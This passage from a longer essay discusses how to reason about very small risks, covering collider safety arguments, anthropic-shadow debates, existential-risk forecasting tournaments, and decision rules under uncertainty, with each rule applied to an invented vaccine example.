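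The bounds based on the Moon are also weaker than they appear. They come from assuming that cosmic rays would have produced an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. In that case the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence against a risk of that size. The standard behind the rule of three requires an average of three, which would raise each bound threefold.

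### Comparison with radiation standards

The main bound from the stars looks excellent when compared with the risk of driving, since it implies that ten years of RHIC would expose each person to at most the risk of a two-mile drive. By Premise 3, anyone who drives should have agreed to the experiment.

Kent compared the bounds with the rules for radioactive waste instead. Britain's radiation authority wanted operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm from a disposal site until it was below one in a million. The accidents that this rule covers would typically kill fewer than ten people, and he took five as a round figure. If a risk of killing everyone must have no more expected deaths than that, the limit is

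0.000001 × 5 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

or one in a million billion. The main bound from the stars is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, about two million times weaker, and the most cautious bound from the Moon is a billion times weaker. If future generations count too, Kent suggested, the limit might have to be ten million times stricter still.

Some people involved in collider policy had proposed that an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. This argument has the same form as the argument from driving, and Kent rejected it for much the same reason that Premise 3 fails. One risk, however large, does not justify imposing another that people could easily avoid. He acknowledged RHIC's scientific benefits but thought that nobody would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. He argued that a risk of extinction with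 the same expected death toll is at least as bad.

However, Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would be almost impossible to meet by argument. If a safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a relevant flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100 billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that. If experiments had to meet the limit before going ahead, it might rule out any for which someone can describe a possible disaster. Kent replied to a similar complaint that careful research could lower such bounds a great deal, and that some delay is acceptable.

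Kent's objection shows that the astronomical evidence was not reassuring enough by itself, but it does not show that RHIC was dangerous. An upper bound on the risk is compatible with a risk of zero, and physicists also had theoretical reasons for confidence. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be stable, small pieces of it would have to be stable and negatively charged, and RHIC would have to be able to make them. Physicists generally find the arguments against all three conditions convincing, and Kent did not dispute them.

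### Layers of argument at the Large Hadron Collider

A longer argument is harder to trust because each step may contain an error. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in the calculation based on exploding stars. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far above the bound the calculation puts on the risk.

A later safety case, for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), was better designed. The LHC, a more powerful machine near Geneva, began operating in late 2009. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black hole it made would evaporate at once. If one did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, in which case similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. If black holes were both stable and neutral,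 either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

A flaw in one of these arguments leaves the others in place. If each had a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the rest, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The true chance is higher because the arguments share some physics and so are not fully independent.

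Giddings and Mangano concluded that black holes at the LHC posed no significant risk, but they gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have published no odds for such a disaster, though Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Such a number describes the risk only if the physics is right, and the chance of a mistake in the physics is vastly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

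Ord and colleagues thought the LHC needed further analysis. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they considered it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument. Asking for such an argument is reasonable when so much is at stake, but they gave no reason to think the chance was higher, and a flaw in the safety argument would not by itself enable the machine to make dangerous black holes.

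### Survival as evidence

The cosmic-ray argument relies partly on the Earth's survival. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) object that nobody could have observed anything else. If a type of event kills everyone, all observers will find that it has never happened on their planet, whether it is common or rare. Survival therefore seems to be weak evidence that such events are rare, just as the fact that no living driver has died in a crash is weak evidence that fatal crashes are rare.

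Ćirković and colleagues use a simple model to show how survivorship distorts the record of disasters that people sometimes survive. Suppose that every million years there is a 50 percent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, and that humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Of 100 such periods, 50 have no eruption, 5 have one that humans survive and 45 end in extinction. Survivors looking back at a period will find an eruption in 5 cases out of 55, or 1 in 11, although the true chance was 1 in 2. The historical record therefore makes eruptions look 5.5 times rarer than they are. This factor grows as the event gets deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly have killed everyone.

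Other evidence can help. Astronomers can look for asteroids directly, and the other planets and many very old stars have not turned into black holes or strange matter. Vacuum decay is harder to assess because it would arrive at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) proposed getting around the problem by using the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay strikes any region of space at a constant rate, after an average wait of *τ*, the chance that a region is still intact at time *t* is e^(−*t*/*τ*). If *τ* were 1 billion years, a region would be e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to be intact 5 billion years after the Big Bang as 9 billion years after it. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, so *τ* is probably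 long.

Using a model of how fast habitable planets form, they calculated that *τ* is at least 2.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence, and at least 1.1 billion with 99.9 percent confidence. This puts the natural risk below about one in a billion a year. The Brookhaven report had suggested that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as a collider does, so they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

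In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the date the Earth formed provides no evidence about most catastrophes. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so a planet that forms late is as likely to survive its first 4 billion years as one that forms early. This objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would also prevent new planets from forming. Kent also objected that, under sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report supports a factor of 10 rather than 1,000, which would make the bound for colliders 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

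### Thomas's criticism

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this problem does not exist. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where volcanoes on Earth cannot hurt her. Only Jill would have been alive to record the Earth's destruction, but both know the same history of eruptions, so they should draw the same conclusion from it. Jill can obviously treat the Earth's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, so Jack can too.

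His explanation of the 5.5-fold error is that it leaves out what survival itself reveals. If the chance of an eruption in each period is *p* and the chance of surviving one is *q*, the probability of finding *k* eruptions in *n* periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to

*pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) × *qᵏ*

The last factor does not contain *p*, so it does not affect which values of *p* fit the evidence best. The best estimate is *k*/*n*, the observed frequency, as it would be for a coin. The general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* has the same form.

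Suppose Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods and wants to know whether the chance per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2. The second comparison makes the record seem misleading, but the two combined still favor 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1.

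*Against Anthropic Shadow* had made a similar argument with a planet whose sky is blue only if certain catastrophes have not happened. The color of the sky adds nothing to what the planet's inhabitants can already learn from their historical record.

Thomas also reworked the calculation about vacuum decay. If everyone's evidence includes 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay, *τ* is at least 4.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence, the same result as the rule of three. Tegmark and Bostrom's lower bound was 2.5 billion years, so in this case a deep disagreement about method changes the bound by less than a factor of two.

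Thomas's argument seems right about Jack and Jill, but it depends on treating the chance of an eruption like the chance of a coin landing heads, even when the result affects how many people will ever exist. He acknowledges that treating them alike is controversial. If he is right, a driver with forty years of safe commuting may also apply the rule of three to their own record, even though only a living driver could do so.

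Thomas's criticism also affects the case for model uncertainty. Ord and colleagues cited RHIC as proof that expert safety arguments contain hidden flaws, because the collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety report ignored observer selection. If Thomas is correct, the omission was not a flaw, and several careful researchers wrongly believed for years that it was. Their mistake would also support the view that experts' arguments about extreme risks are often less reliable than they look.

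### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When no calculation is available, another approach is to ask people who are good at judging probabilities. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament about nuclear war, engineered diseases, artificial intelligence and other threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* puts the number of participants at 169. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on questions about the next year or two, and 89 were experts. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answers are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*:

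| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |

The two groups differed most about artificial intelligence and least about nuclear war. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's estimates much, although they had four months to exchange arguments and could earn money by persuading others. People who gave one threat a high probability also tended to give the others high probabilities, which suggests that their answers depended on their general outlook as well as their knowledge of each threat.

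The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually worried.

How the question is asked may affect the estimate even more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed members of the public. Some answered in percentages, while others saw examples of familiar low-probability events and then answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that the stated risks of extinction were about six orders of magnitude lower with odds, a difference that turns 5 percent into 1 in 20 million. A staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers.

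In the experiments on causes of death, the choice of anchor usually changed guesses only two- or threefold, but those subjects knew something about how often people die of asthma or murder. A millionfold difference suggests that most people have no number in mind for extinction and take one from the form of the question. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write "1 percent" on one form and "1 in 10 million" on another and mean the same thing by both.

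The survey changed the format and the examples together, so it cannot show which had more influence. Readers of the announcement disagreed about this, and one proposed a new survey pairing percentages with some very rare examples, such as death by lightning, and odds with only more common ones, such as the roll of a die. Examples of very rare events may lower answers, and a percentage scale may raise them, so the lower answers are not necessarily better.

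It is also unknown how much the format affected the tournament itself. The staff member expected a smaller effect there, because experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered diseases was 0.01 percent, so they were at least willing to use numbers well below 1 percent. But if the format moved their answers even tenfold, it would change how extinction compares with driving. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, a 1 percent chance of extinction is about 130 micromorts a year, slightly more than the 110 from American traffic, while a 0.1 percent chance is about 13.

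The participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, and much has changed since, especially in artificial intelligence. Their forecasts are now more useful as evidence of how people estimate such risks than as estimates of the risks themselves.

The institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions settled by mid-2025. This result gives no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction, and even a clear difference in accuracy would not have given a strong one. If all 38 questions had been about independent disasters, each with a 6 percent chance of happening, there would still have been nearly a 10 percent chance that none of them happened. Testing whether someone can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand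 risk would take thousands of questions about rare events.

The institute has also been looking for better ways to ask about low probabilities. A forum comment, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests comparative judgments. A forecaster might say whether extinction this century is more or less likely than their own death in a car crash. Many people find this easier than choosing between 0.1 and 0.001 percent, but the familiar event could anchor their answers. Researchers would therefore need to try several familiar events and check whether the answers agree.

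## How to decide when the probability is unknown

A person offered a new vaccine must accept or refuse it even if nobody knows whether the chance of a delayed harm is closer to 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Refusing leaves them open to an infection that may also have delayed effects, as chickenpox does when the virus returns decades later as shingles. There are several rules for making such choices, and applying them all to one example shows where they disagree.

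Suppose a young adult is sure to catch a new virus. All the harms in this example are fatal, so we can measure them in micromorts. The virus kills 40 in every million unvaccinated people soon after infection. The vaccine kills 2 in a million and prevents 80 percent of the deaths from infection, early or late. The vaccine and the infection might each have a hidden late harm. The vaccine's would kill 1 in 1,000 recipients, and the infection's would kill 1 in 1,000 unvaccinated people.

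| Risk, in micromorts | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Known early deaths | 2 + 8 = 10 | 40 |
| Late deaths from the vaccine, if it has a late harm | 1,000 | 0 |
| Late deaths from the infection, if it has a late harm | 200 | 1,000 |

If *p* is the chance that the vaccine has such a harm and *q* the chance that the infection does, the total risks are

vaccinated: 10 + 1,000*p* + 200*q*

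unvaccinated: 40 + 1,000*q*

The numbers are invented, though the 40 and the 80 percent resemble the Covid figures for young adults.

### Expected value and the point where the choice flips

The standard rule is to choose the option with the better expected value, which here means the lower total. This example leaves out the infection's late effects for now by setting *q* to zero. If *p* is 1 percent, the vaccine carries 20 micromorts and refusing it carries 40. If *p* is 5 percent, the vaccine carries 60 and refusing it still carries 40. So the rule gives opposite answers for two guesses that are both easy to defend.

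It is more useful to ask which value of *p* makes the options equal. Without a late harm, the vaccine is better by 30 micromorts. With one, it is worse by 970. The choice flips at

*p* = 30 ÷ (30 + 970) = 0.03

or 3 percent. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give a formula of the same form for a doctor deciding whether to treat a possible illness aggressively or just watch it. The method goes back to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds, one below which a doctor should neither test nor treat and one above which the doctor should treat without testing. More information is worth its cost only when the estimate lies between them.

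People who could never agree on a value for *p* may still agree that it is below 3 percent, and then they have nothing left to argue about. If they disagree even about that, they at least know which disagreement matters. The threshold also depends on how common the late harm would be:

| Late deaths if the harm exists | Chance of the harm at which refusing becomes better |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 recipients | None, since the vaccine is better even if the harm is certain |
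| 1 in 20,000 | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.3% |
| Every recipient | 0.003% |

Someone worried about a harm as rare as narcolepsy after Pandemrix would therefore have to think it more likely than not before refusing the vaccine. Allowing for the infection's late effects raises the threshold further. In the original example, it becomes 3 percent plus 0.8*q*, or 7 percent if *q* is 5 percent.

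### Pascal's mugging

Worryingly, the worse the imagined harm in the last table, the smaller the probability needed to decide the matter. For a patient who cares only about their own survival, that probability can't fall below 0.003 percent, because the vaccine can do no worse than kill them. For a government, it can fall further. Vaccinating 10 million of these young adults would save about 300 lives. If someone claims that the vaccine will eventually end the human race, and officials value the lost future at a quadrillion lives, a chance above 3 in 10 trillion would be enough to forbid the program.

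This is a version of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment published in 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality. An unarmed stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you pay him. You hardly believe him, but he can always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubt. Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer in *Pascal's mugging*. The mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. Even if the chance that he keeps his promise is only 1 in 10 quadrillion, the expected gain is 100 days.

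Almost everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet, but they disagree about why. Yudkowsky wrote in *Pascal's Mugging* that he had no satisfactory answer. One proposal is to cap how much any outcome can matter, which means that extra deaths barely count beyond some point. Another is that bigger promises are less believable, so the probability may fall as fast as the prize grows. This seems right when a stranger is inventing numbers, but it helps less when the stakes don't depend on the mugger's word. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, for example, the mugger relies on the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action affects humanity's long-term future.

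A low probability alone does not make an argument a mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* gives the example of voting, which many people think worthwhile although one vote hardly ever decides an election. Close elections are on record, but no record or mechanism supports the claim that the vaccine will end humanity. A government can reasonably ask for a record or a mechanism before including such a claim in its calculation.

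### Ignoring negligible risks

A blunter approach is to ignore any risk below a fixed probability, usually one in a million. Philosophers and lawyers call such risks *de minimis*. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, mentions that the US Food and Drug Administration interpreted a legal ban on carcinogens in food as covering only those that pose a risk above that level.

In the example, the vaccine's late harm falls below one micromort when *p* is under 0.1 percent. Ignoring it is then safe, because a risk that small could not outweigh a known benefit of 30 micromorts. But some versions of the rule apply the cutoff to the probability alone, however bad the outcome. Under these versions, people can dismiss the mugger's threat, but a government would also have to ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a defective vaccine kills 20 million people.

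In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that no version of the principle, which ignores risks below some probability, is acceptable as a theory of how to choose. Any exact cutoff is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why a risk of 1 in a million is negligible and a slightly larger one is not. More seriously, ignored risks add up. Suppose 100 towns of 100,000 people each consider using a chemical that has a 0.9 in a million chance of killing each resident. Every town finds the risk negligible, yet together they should expect nine deaths. Applying the cutoff to the whole population solves this, but officials would then have to consider every other risk those people face, now and later, which is the work the rule was meant to save them.

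Driving has the same problem. A day's 30-mile commute carries 0.33 micromorts, so a driver who applies the cutoff each morning will ignore the risk for forty years, even though it adds up to about 3,000 micromorts. The driver would also have no reason to fasten a seat belt on any given day. Lundgren and Stefánsson make this point with two playground paints that are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer. Anyone should choose the safer paint, but a rule that ignores the risk treats the two as equally good.

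Aven and Seif consider the de minimis principle useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, defends a version that replaces low probability with abnormality. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A bridge collapsing on a calm day would need one, but a lottery win would not. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) reject this version too, in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* A cutoff is still a sensible way to save time for someone who first checks how often the exposure repeats, how many people share it, and whether avoiding it has any drawbacks.

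### Ellsberg's urns and the worst-case rule

An expected value calculation gives the same result whether a 50 percent probability is guessed or counted. In 1961 the American analyst Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which most people treat the two differently. As *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance* explains, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colors. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color they have to bet on.

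No single set of probabilities fits that preference. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the first urn must think that red has less than a 50 percent chance in the second. If they also prefer the first urn for black, they must think the same of black. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100 percent. This preference is called ambiguity aversion. *Mapping the Cognitive Biases Related to Vaccination* lists it as a possible cause of vaccine hesitancy, because people may prefer a disease's known danger to a vaccine's unclear one.

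In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this caution into a rule in *Maxmin expected utility*. The person calculates each option's expected value under every probability they consider reasonable, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. A bet that pays $100 has an expected value of $50 on the first urn. If the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 40 to 60 percent, the same bet on either color there could be worth as little as $40, so a person following the rule bets on the first urn.

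A related rule is minimax regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines regret as how far an option falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table applies both rules to the vaccine.

| Reasonable range for *p* | Reasonable range for *q* | Worst case, vaccinated | Worst case, unvaccinated | Largest regret, vaccinated | Largest regret, unvaccinated |
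|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0 | 110 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 0–10% | 0–10% | 130 | 140 | 70 | 110 |
| 0–20% | 0–20% | 250 | 240 | 170 | 190 |

In the first row, the person worries about the vaccine's late effects but not the infection's, and both rules lead to refusal. In the second, they are equally unsure about both, and both rules lead to vaccination. Much apparent caution about a new vaccine may come from using the first row's assumptions when the second row's fit better. In the third row, the rules give different answers. The worst-case rule leads to refusal because a vaccinated person faces the vaccine's unknown harm plus a fifth of the infection's.

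*On the effect of uncertainty on personal vaccination decisions* (Courbage and Peter, 2021) uses a milder rule that averages the best and worst cases. Courbage and Peter find that doubt about a vaccine's side effects or effectiveness always makes ambiguity-averse people less willing to have it, but doubt about the disease can make them more or less willing. Doubt about the disease can discourage vaccination partly because, in their model, the vaccine lowers the chance of illness by a fixed number of percentage points, so it does no more good when the disease is common than when it is rare. When a vaccine prevents a fixed share of cases, as in the example, doubt about the disease favors vaccination.

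Scholars have long disputed whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, note that it violates the main axioms of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. The economist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that anyone can turn the second urn into a fair bet by tossing a coin to choose the color. But Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, wrote that many reasonable people do not wish to obey the axioms in such cases, and that their choices are deliberate and orderly.

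Raiffa's coin toss works for urns because the two colors are symmetric, but no coin toss makes up for not knowing a vaccine's late effects. A better reason to distrust the worst-case rule is that its answer, as with imprecise probability, depends on which probabilities the person allows. The answer changes between the second and third rows only because the person allowed a few more pessimistic probabilities.

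*Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a compromise. A choice is objectively rational if it is at least as good under every reasonable probability, and subjectively rational if it passes the worst-case test. In the second row, neither option is better under every probability. The worst-case test favors vaccination, but nobody could prove to someone who refuses it that they are wrong.

### The precautionary principle

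Governments have written a similar caution into law as the precautionary principle. Under its weak version, a lack of proof of harm does not justify inaction. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, states should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage because the science is uncertain. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials issued in 1998, does this for any activity that threatens health or the environment. The strictest form that Sunstein discusses would prohibit an activity that might do substantial harm until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk.

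Sunstein accepts the weak version, which he calls a truism. He objects that the strong version gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from dangerous ones but also deprives patients of drugs that would have saved them. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Costly limits on arsenic in public water may lead people to use private wells that contain more arsenic.

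The strong principle forbids the vaccine, for example, because nobody can show that it has no late harm, but it also forbids withholding the vaccine, because nobody can show that letting the infection spread is harmless. A supporter could answer that the principle covers only what people do, not what viruses do. The principle would then give some guidance, but the supporter would need a reason to treat harm from acting as worse than harm from not acting, and omission bias is not a reason. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable mainly because people look at one of the risks and overlook the others, sometimes because they believe nature is benign.

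*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends the strong version of the principle by limiting it to ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. It leaves everything else to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It argues that even small chances of ruin are unacceptable because they add up as people keep taking them. If each new technology carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance that at least one of 10,000 such technologies causes ruin is 63 percent. For 50,000 technologies, it is over 99 percent.

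They also answer the objection that people take a risk whenever they cross the road. Pedestrian deaths, like the car accidents that Taleb later contrasted with Covid, do not spread, so they cannot add up to extinction.

The paper excludes vaccination from the principle in a single sentence, on the grounds that it poses no systemic risk. That is probably correct, but it needs more argument, because the paper objects to genetically modified crops partly on the grounds that nearly everyone eats them. Billions of people may also receive the same vaccine, and a hidden defect would affect them all at once. If 5 billion people had the vaccine in the example and the late harm was real, 5 million would die. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but 99.9 percent of recipients would survive, and the harm would not spread from them to anyone else. To count as ruin, a late harm would have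 to kill or sterilize a large share of recipients. A live vaccine that can spread between people, such as the oral polio vaccine, comes closer to posing a risk of ruin, although its spread has never threatened humanity as a whole.

The virus fits the description of ruin better than the vaccine does, because it multiplies and crosses borders, and Taleb and colleagues list pandemics among the dangers of a connected world. But they warn against adding new interventions to fight a threat of ruin, and prefer to remove whatever is spreading it. A government following that advice would restrict travel before it vaccinated anyone.

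Limiting the principle to ruin doesn't fully answer Sunstein's objection. Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as infinitely bad, so any genuine chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. If both the vaccine and the unchecked virus have even a tiny chance of ending humanity, the principle forbids both. They reply that some chances are practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. That reply works for everyday acts like scratching one's nose, but a new vaccine has no such record. Deciding which of its dangers are genuine requires the judgment about probability that the principle was meant to avoid.

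### When unknowns on both sides cancel

If both options have unknown dangers, and nothing suggests that either set is worse, one approach is to ignore those dangers and compare the known risks. In the example, that leaves 10 micromorts for the vaccine against 40 for the alternative, which favors the vaccine. Ord and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why nobody should worry about dropping a pencil.

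Dominitz and Manski make the idea more exact. Like Kaplan and Garrick, they add a last line for whatever nobody has thought of, but they give it a weight between 0 and 1 that need not be a probability. It then matters how much worse one option's surprises could be than the other's. With a weight of 0.01, the vaccine's known advantage of 30 micromorts is enough to favor it as long as its surprises could not be more than 3,000 micromorts worse than the infection's. If they could be, the known figures are not enough to decide. So unknown dangers need not cancel exactly, as long as we can put a low enough limit on the difference between them.

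The unknown risks cancel less well when one exposure is certain and the other only possible. Everyone who has the vaccine takes on its unknown risk, but someone who refuses it may never catch the virus. When infection is certain and *p* and *q* are equal, the vaccine is better until both exceed 15 percent. If the chance of infection is 50 percent, the known risks become 6 and 20 micromorts, and the vaccine is better only until *p* and *q* exceed about 2.3 percent.

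Dominitz and Manski cite the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who think precaution makes sense when one option is well understood, the other depends on unknowns, and most surprises are unpleasant. A new measles vaccine would fit these conditions because doctors have observed measles for centuries, but a new vaccine against a new virus fits them less well. An mRNA vaccine also makes the body produce a viral protein that infection would produce anyway, so a late harm from that protein would count against both options, while a late harm from the coating around the mRNA would count only against the vaccine.

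Refusing is easier to reverse than accepting, since a person can have the vaccine next month but cannot return a dose. Suppose that *p* is 1 percent, that a month's wait has a 10 percent chance of revealing the harm if it exists, and that *q* is zero. Waiting is then worth

0.01 × 0.1 × 970 ≈ 1 micromort

If 2 percent of people catch the virus each month, waiting adds a risk of at most 0.02 × 32, or about 0.6 micromorts, so it is slightly better than not waiting, but at 10 percent a month it is worse. Waiting also depends on other people going first, because nobody would learn anything if everyone waited.

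A government can limit how many people are exposed to any one unknown risk. Suppose it plans to vaccinate 30 million people, and any new vaccine has a 1 percent chance of a late harm that kills 1 recipient in 1,000. The expected toll is 300 deaths whether everyone gets the same vaccine or three unrelated vaccines go to 10 million people each. With one vaccine, there is a 1 percent chance of 30,000 deaths. With three, there is about a 3 percent chance that at least one proves harmful, but each harmful vaccine would kill 10,000 people, and the chance that all three are harmful is only one in a million.
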